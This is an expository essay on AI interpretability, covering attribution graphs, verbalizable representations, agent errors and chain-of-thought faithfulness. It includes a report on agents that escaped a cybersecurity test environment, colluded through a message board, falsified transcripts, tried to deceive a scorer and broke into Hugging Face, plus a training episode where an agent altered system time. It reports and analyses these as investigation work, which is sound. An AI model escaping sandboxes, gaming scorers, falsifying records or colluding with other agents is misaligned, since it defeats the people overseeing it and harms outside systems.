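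When a user asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, and separately learned its own method of adding during training. The mismatch is easy to miss because the written account describes a correct way to add the two numbers.

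Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described the same ability differently, starting from the waves in the model's representations of numbers. Their results fit a version of the Clock method, which small networks seemed to use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are largely coarse and fine versions of that method. But some of the features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described simply in terms of waves. So even two-digit addition, the most thoroughly studied thing a language model does, has more than one partial explanation.

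### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to make precise, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The figure does not mean they understood a quarter of the model, because even a successful graph showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms behind the answer, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. The estimate also depends on the researchers' own judgment of explanations for answers they had already seen, and explaining a known answer is easier than predicting a new one.

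Their work on poems tests prediction better. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found that after the first line of a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for a word that could end the second. They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This is a prediction about new cases, but it covers only one word in one kind of text.

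One cause of the failures is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended and offered three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

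A model's response to unusual text can also be hard to explain. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. This seriously limits safety work, since people who attack models use unusual text on purpose.

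A larger dictionary of features can reproduce more of a model's activations while making it harder for a person to state a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the cases, and the features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

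Finally, when researchers intervene on both models, the replacement gradually diverges from the original. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over many layers, so the graphs describe a feature's immediate effects more reliably than its distant ones.

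### Explaining the weights themselves

A graph covers one prompt, and nobody can draw one for every prompt a model might receive. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, so an explanation of the weights would cover far more. Researchers can try this with the replacement model, because they can calculate a fixed weight between any two of its features.

Most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same few thousand dimensions, so almost every pair has some connection, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, and many had no clear relation to games. The results made more sense when they counted pairs that are often active together more heavily. But this correction can hide a feature that suppresses another, since the two would rarely be active at once. The approach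 worked well when the researchers considered only the 2,931 features in the 18-layer model that respond to two-digit sums.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's original weights into components that add up to the whole, without building a replacement model. They trained the components so that each would be as simple as possible and the network would need only a few of them for any one input. If this worked on a language model, the components would be parts of the model itself, and there would be no error nodes. They demonstrated the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, so the results are evidence that the idea is workable but don't explain any more of a language model.

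### Concepts a model can put into words

More recent work on Anthropic's models shows how misleading the share of variation can be. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a slight change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations at that position and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

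J = average of ∂(final activations)/∂(activations at this layer)

Combining J with the table the model uses to turn final activations into words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because a direction might lead to a word in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

Usually no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that such a small set can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, so someone who judged explanations by that measure would probably ignore it.

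The J-space affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers much more than its size suggests. The researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with the representation of another. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest, and swapped each part separately with equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

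The same was true of steps that the model never wrote down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and then to eight. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts that needed such a step, swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When the researchers also prevented the second swap from affecting the J-space indirectly, it worked in only 6% of cases.

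A copy of the activations could therefore capture 90% of the variation and still lose much of what the model uses for this kind of reasoning. But the J-space also leaves a good deal unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish, so producing the right language evidently did not depend on the direction for "Spanish".

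The J-space gives access to some of the steps between a question and an answer, but much of what makes a model fluent lies outside it. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. On two-step factual questions, swapping a single direction produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These are good results for predicting the effect of a change, but the questions came from a narrow set for which the researchers already knew the unstated intermediate step.

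Results from the 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how differently the three measures can come out:

| What researchers measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations | Features reproduce all but 11.5% in the 18-layer model | Whether the missing part matters |
| Performance recovered | The replacement for that model picks the same next token on half of a difficult set of prompts | Whether it does so by the same method |
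| Behaviour predicted | An inserted rhyme word ends the line in 70% of cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a swapped step changes the answer in 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How people would do on behaviours nobody selected |

The last row has no overall percentage because nobody has a list of everything a language model does. A researcher can report the share of 90 prompts on which an intervention changed the output, but the share of all behaviours explained depends on how one counts behaviours. Adding 36 and 59, for example, could count as a behaviour in itself or as one of ten thousand cases of a single behaviour, adding two-digit numbers.

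### Long answers and agents

Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. In their survey, they list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

Longer outputs widen the gap between what a model does and what has been explained, even if the model stays the same. An attribution graph explains one token. If a researcher needed an hour for each graph, a 500-token answer would take her more than twelve working weeks, and she would still have to work out how the 500 explanations fit together. Agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps, are harder still to explain because each action changes the input for the next.

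*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examined a simple failure of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, carried out tasks on live websites and was given a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, the model tried to type into a search box, although the list offered no such action.

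The researchers could often predict an invalid action before the model had written anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt rated the invalid one as more likely to be a mistake 80% of the time. They also steered the model along a direction from a similar probe, taken at the point where the model starts to specify its target. This corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole set, the number of invalid actions would fall from about 675 to 200.

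But they could not find the mechanism. Strengthening or weakening particular attention heads and layers corrected at most 8.9% of the invalid actions, which suggests that no small group of components is responsible. An existing sparse autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, produced no features clearly connected to the failure. The successful direction also lost much of its effect when the team changed the format of the action list, so the direction partly represented the format.

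The usual experiments were also hard to set up. To locate the cause of an answer, researchers often compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as naming Dallas instead of Oakland. But two steps of an agent's work may differ in the page, the task and everything that happened before. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, but the model then made an invalid choice only 38% of the time, and after that one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Scrambling the list of actions was also inconclusive, because in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the name from its own history.

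The study covers one small model and one kind of error, so larger agents' errors may be easier or harder to trace. It does show that engineers can predict and control a model's errors without being able to explain them. An engineer could use the probe to stop many of these errors before they happened and still not know what in the page, the task or the earlier steps had led the model to look for a search box.

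## Whether a past action can be reconstructed

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cybersecurity. Investigators then tried to establish what the agents had done, what they had been trying to achieve, and why the models were disposed to act that way, but had much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

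On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published another. In the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote at most thirty passages from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the others.

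### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a particular string of characters, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

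The investigators' two main records were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and reasoning trace. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

The investigators at first had far fewer transcripts, about 285, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, they took messages from the board and searched the set for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and found the authors of only a quarter of them in the set. It then assembled a broader collection using a simpler search. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more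 to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

At least 96 transcripts contain entries that an agent had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The broad course of events is still well established, because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own records support one another. A single line in one transcript is weaker evidence. Some basic facts are also missing, such as why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know.

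### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Many of them instead spent days on elaborate schemes to deceive the scoring program. Someone who knows only what they did and how OpenAI scored them can't make sense of this behavior.

The reasoning traces clear this up. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents were acting on a mistake, and investigators could hardly have discovered it without the traces. (Words like "mistake" and "motive" are shorthand here for patterns in what the agents wrote and did. The inquiry did not depend on whether the agents had beliefs in the way people do.)

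Wijk and colleagues also wanted to know why the agents had turned to Hugging Face. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason it found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
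| To explore whatever might turn up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%.

OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. This differs less from Wijk and colleagues' account than it seems to, since an agent looking for records of earlier runs might have wanted either the answers in them or clues about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their emphasis on the scorer is nevertheless more convincing, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

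The numbers in the table are less certain than they look, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels. Even if every transcript were only a million tokens long, and many were longer, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being described. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can study by hand.

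### Working from documents

The researchers who explained how a network performs modular addition changed its internal components and measured the effect. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the research model that powered about 95% of the agents. They worked more like historians, who compare letters, diaries and minutes to find out why a government went to war. A minister may have written a memo to justify an invasion already decided on, so historians do not assume that the reasons it gives led to the decision.

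The same doubt applies to reasoning traces. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These considerations may have led it to continue, or it might have continued whatever it wrote. A plausible account can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

A trace has one advantage over a memo written after the event, because a model reads its own earlier text and can be influenced by it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Lanham and colleagues measured this influence by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes into them, then checking whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the trace. They found that how much answers depended on the trace varied greatly from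 task to task.

### How often models mention what influenced them

A more direct test is to influence a model in a known way and check whether its trace shows that influence. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is A, and the model answers A. The remark very likely changed the answer, so a faithful trace should include it.

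Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some relied on the model's tendency to agree with people, while others put the answer in the question's metadata or in what looked like material from the grading system. The researchers counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young repeated the design in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

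| Model | Study | Cases in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

These results show that no single figure can describe how faithful traces are. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did. The type of hint also mattered, with models acknowledging 53.9% of appeals to agreement but only 35.5% of hints that played on consistency. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) adds the cue's position and manner of delivery to these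 factors.

The rates also depend on the scorer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares automatic methods for deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three such methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to agreement, some methods matched each other barely more often than chance would predict. This is partly because a trace can mention a professor's opinion without indicating whether the model relied on it.

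Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint, which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a keyword count, since a final answer is often a short summary. But the gap is a good reason for investigators to insist on seeing the raw traces, as Wijk and colleagues did.

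The main lesson for the Hugging Face inquiry is that an agent's failure to mention a thought is weak evidence that it didn't have it. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which did so. The transcripts can show that no agent alerted a human, but not how many came close without writing it down. The counts of motives in the table could be too low for the same reason. If agents that wanted to help one another mentioned it only 25% of the time, the 21 that mentioned it would correspond to 84 that had the motive. Nobody knows the right rate for these agents, and a rate from multiple-choice questions may be badly off for work that lasted days.

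### Why the traces may still be good evidence

According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that someone monitoring a model doesn't need a perfect transcript of its computation, only text that reliably accompanies the behaviour they are looking for. The traces of cheating in ExploitGym easily meet this standard. OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" in them about trying to deceive the scorer. It also claims that its current trace-monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

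Another result from the Anthropic experiment makes this openness surprising. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes, had increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The difference may be due to the difficulty of the task. A model can take an answer from a hint in a single step without writing about it. A plan that takes days requires a longer chain of reasoning, which has to pass through the text because a network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. The agents also had to write to one another to cooperate.

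This argument works better for plans than for motives. An agent can't easily carry out a forty-step project without writing some of the steps down, but an inclination to go along with other agents could affect its choice at every step without ever being written down. A trace may also contain reasoning that its readers miss, since Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can encode reasoning in a hidden form.

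A better reason to trust these particular traces is that the agents were indifferent to whether anyone read them. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but the investigators saw no sign that they were inclined to falsify their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Historians trust a private diary more than a speech for similar reasons. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents ignored the risk that their reasoning would be read. They suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the models had little occasion to learn to disguise it.

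Future investigators may not have such good documents. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can learn what they need to know about a model's behaviour from its trace. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, mostly in adversarial evaluations. Such a decrease may matter little in ordinary work, but people most need to reconstruct a model's reasoning after it has done something it might have had reason to hide.

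### Running the model again

People who have a model's weights can come close to rerunning a past action with one piece of information removed, so they can test a motive. Historians have to infer motives from documents because they can't rerun events this way.

To investigate the disagreement about whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer, a researcher could restart some agents from just before they joined the attack and give half of them a full and accurate description of the scorer. Agents that wanted information would then have little reason to continue, while those that wanted solutions would have as much reason as before. She could also test the agent that cited its peers by deleting that sentence from its trace and letting it continue a hundred times. If it joined the attack just as often, the sentence probably wasn't what led it to join.

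This would not recreate the whole incident, because each agent was responding to hundreds of others. It would also require the research model, which OpenAI told the investigators it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

OpenAI has run one experiment of this general kind. It built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced the sparse instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. These results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

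The evaluation also contained an accidental experiment. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the makers of ExploitGym believe that some of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

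This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, and it doesn't depend on the reasons they gave. It doesn't show how being stuck had that effect. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, so some may have reached the board only because a hard task kept them running longer.

### Why the models were disposed to act this way

The models were given an impossible task and broke into another company to find out how it was graded. Most people would not do that, so explaining it requires looking at the models' training, which METR's inquiry did not cover. The Decoder reports that METR treats root causes as a separate investigation, which would cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to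 take weeks or months.

OpenAI has looked into some of this itself by searching old traces from the training runs that led to the research model. It found that cheating became more common as training went on, and so did attempts to probe parts of the computer system unrelated to the task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

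It also found cases in which training had rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to post a message with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that it had more control over the computer than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. The training process counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

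OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits what we would expect from a procedure that depends only on the outcome, but the evidence for it is still circumstantial. Many things change during a training run, and people searching it in hindsight will find episodes that resemble what happened later. OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of leaving messages grew out of training in which they had used an official collaboration tool. That could be right, but a rising line on a graph is also consistent with other explanations.

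The most convincing way to get a firmer answer would be to retrain the model without the tasks that rewarded this behaviour and see whether it still appeared, but this would be very expensive for a large model. Barez and colleagues survey cheaper methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, some by tracing its effect through successive stages of training. Researchers could also look inside the finished model for activity that accompanies an impossible task, then suppress it to see whether the agent gives up, much as Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. OpenAI still has the research model's weights in restricted storage, so the suppression experiments are still possible if it allows them.

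## Why developers favour performance over explanation

A developer might be able to explain an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by retraining the model without the tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, but it could not then use that computing power to train a better model. People who think performance displaces explanation believe that developers usually choose the better model, and that this choice is a large part of why their systems remain unexplained.

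The shortage of explanations does not by itself show that developers' preference for performance caused it. Better evidence would be systems that developers left unexplained even though they were easy to explain, or explanation projects that developers dropped while the work was going well.

### Two cultures of statistics

The preference for prediction was once a minority view among statisticians. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman compared nature to a black box that takes in some variables, such as this morning's weather, and produces others, such as this afternoon's smog. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume a formula for the inside of the box, fit its constants to the data and use those constants to draw conclusions about nature. Others treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts the outputs well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians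 belonged to the first group and 2% to the second.

Breiman had joined the minority during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, and failed because the forecasts raised too many false alarms. In another, he wanted to tell from a cheap laboratory measurement whether a compound contained chlorine. He had data on 30,000 compounds, kept 5,000 for testing, and built a decision tree that was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked what model he had assumed for the data.

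Breiman thought explanations had value, but he complained that his colleagues believed ones they had hardly tested. In a simulation with seven variables, the standard tests accepted a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved. Different formulas could therefore fit the same data, pass every test and lead to different conclusions about nature. Prediction on new cases was a harder test to pass. Breiman even argued that models built for prediction could give more reliable information about how inputs and outputs are related.

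On this account, performance first displaced explanations that nobody had properly checked, and this helped explanation. The chlorine tree was also a model that people could read. But Breiman's test works equally well on models that nobody can read, and the computer scientists who had taken up prediction outside statistics went on to build many of them.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a paper of lasting influence at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, and told the audience that the field had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly. In a news report that MindBlog (2018) reposted, François Chollet, also at Google, gave the example of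 researchers who adopt favourite ways of setting the learning rate (the step size in training) without knowing why one works better than another.

Facebook's Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics, because theorists study simple things until a complicated one becomes useful. He also thought that insisting on theory had done real damage. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would converge, so researchers abandoned them for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked.

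Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that the problem was one of teaching, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that researchers could use to share what they had learned. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, adds that nobody wants less understanding and that the gap between understanding and practical success has no single cause.

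If LeCun is right about the lost decade, researchers in this field once preferred methods they could analyse to methods that performed better, so they do not always put performance first. He is not neutral, since his own work was part of what the field neglected, and Nguyen describes the early networks' success as mixed. LeCun's engineering examples are also less reassuring than they look. When Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines, about fifty years after James Watt's first steam engines, engineers were still building engines on much the same principle, whereas deep learning may not keep one design for that long.

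### A score for performance and none for understanding

Nguyen explains more fully why developers came to put performance ahead of explanation. Engineers in every field test what they build. Aircraft designers do so to confirm that a machine behaves as well-understood theory predicts, but in AI, he argues, testing substitutes for an understanding that nobody has. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, make this possible because developers can measure a system by its score and then work to raise that score.

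Suppose a team tries ten changes to its training method every week and keeps the one that raises its benchmark score most. If the score rises by 2% each week, it will be about 49% higher after 20 weeks (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), and nobody will have needed to know why any of the changes helped. Medical researchers cannot work like this, because they would have to try ten untested drugs on patients every week.

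Researchers have no agreed way to score explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and compared them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a given number of features. The team found designs that did better on this measure but could not say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error was good for. Researchers working on performance may learn within days whether an idea has succeeded, while those working on explanation may still be unsure after a year. This difference would draw effort towards performance even in a laboratory where everyone valued both equally, so it is a more convincing cause than indifference to understanding.

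Scores can also be misleading. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach, and chatbots that agree with users instead of telling the truth. In such cases, a developer can raise the score without making the system better at what people want from it. A developer who notices this has a reason to look for an explanation, as Anthropic did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in its tests.

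### Larger models and newer ones

To improve a program, researchers once had to devise a better algorithm, which took expertise and some understanding of the problem. Nguyen argues that with deep learning, more data and computing power can often improve a program instead, so developers need explanations less. Earlier statistical models tended to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases when researchers enlarged them, so theory continued to guide progress. Researchers presumably wanted good results just as much then, but understanding was one of the main ways to get them.

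Developers still have good reason to pay for understanding that improves results. Scaling laws and the rules for transferring a step size from a small network to a large one are partial explanations of training, and they are valuable because a failed training run of a large model is very expensive. Explaining how a finished model decides to refuse a request does not help developers avoid a failed run, so they mainly neglect explanations of what training has produced.

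Nguyen argues that understanding also lags because AI researchers create the things they study, and each generation of models brings new abilities and new ways to fail. Atoms, by contrast, stay the same while physicists study them. If a team needed 18 months to explain a model's main behaviours and its company released a new model every six months, the model would be three generations old by the time the team finished. The team would have to work three times as fast to keep up. This lag can occur even if nobody undervalues explanation, though it would be shorter if circuits recurred from model to model.

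### What journals and buyers reward

Competition may add to these pressures. In the report that MindBlog reposted, Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, said a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it explained how the software worked. This is one researcher's impression from 2018, but such an incentive would affect people early in their careers, whatever they thought about explanation.

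Commercial rewards can have a similar effect. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a computer found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

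- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on those records, and they are easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. However, a company can charge for COMPAS but has no obvious way to make money from three rules that fit on a card.

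The COMPAS case comes close to showing that performance displaces explanation, because courts kept using a secret model when a readable one was available. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is not a neural network, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The case is good evidence that a company that sells predictions has a reason to keep its model secret, but it doesn't explain why researchers struggle to understand a neural network even when they have its weights.

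Two other causes on Rudin's list do apply to networks. Researchers now learn deep learning but not how to build interpretable models, and many never try because they believe making a model interpretable always reduces its accuracy. This belief is hard to correct because the people who hold it don't build the models that might disprove it.

Nguyen calls the present imbalance "historically contingent rather than inevitable". The first AI programs applied explicit rules to symbols, and people could trace every step. Deep learning is the latest of several approaches, so a later one might restore the balance. But the early programs were brittle and worked only in narrow settings, and researchers moved on to methods that performed better. If performance decides which approach survives, an explainable one must perform as well to return. Nguyen expects testing to become even more dominant as agents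 spread, unless there is a major theoretical breakthrough. He makes an exception for preventing powerful systems from causing catastrophic harm, which he thinks benchmarks alone cannot achieve.

### Whether an explicable model has to perform worse

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. A chart in its announcement showed explainability falling smoothly as methods became more accurate. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the programme's aim as more explainable models that still performed well. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who took part in the programme, say in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that the goal was to open the black box without sacrificing performance.

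Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She once helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Its most accurate models were simple. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box.

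A definition helps to show what the two sides disagree about. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and measures the price of interpretability as the accuracy lost. In terms of errors,

price = lowest error among interpretable models − lowest error among all models

A short decision tree sorts the red and blue objects without mistakes, so requiring an interpretable model does not reduce accuracy in this task. If only a weighted sum with a cut-off counted as interpretable, the best one would get three of the four objects right, and accuracy would fall by 25 percentage points. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the task and the standard of interpretability.

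By this definition the price can never be negative, because the set of all models includes the interpretable ones. A developer with limited data may still do better with a simple model, since a flexible one can fit chance patterns in the data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) works through the possible cases and finds that interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it.

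Studies of particular tasks have mostly found that using a readable model sacrifices little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two. In the first, opaque models were more accurate than readable ones on 16 classification tasks from drug research, but the difference was limited. The second examined real policy decisions and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

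These results are convincing for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past offences, and Rudin makes her claim mainly about such data. A single pixel or fragment of a word means very little, so a network that processes images or text has to construct its own features. Consistent with this, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) places the trade-off in problems that require a very complex function. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but acknowledges that very small models almost always lose accuracy. That exception matters for language models because nobody has written a short list of rules that can do tasks such as summarising a contract.

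The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off too. In the 1980s, they estimated a monkey's arm movements from its brain activity with a simple formula that they understood well, although it rested on false assumptions. A neural network later estimated the movements more accurately, but few people could say how. Chirimuuta adds that the network's equations, even written out by hand, would be much harder to understand than the formula, because they are nonlinear and have many more terms.

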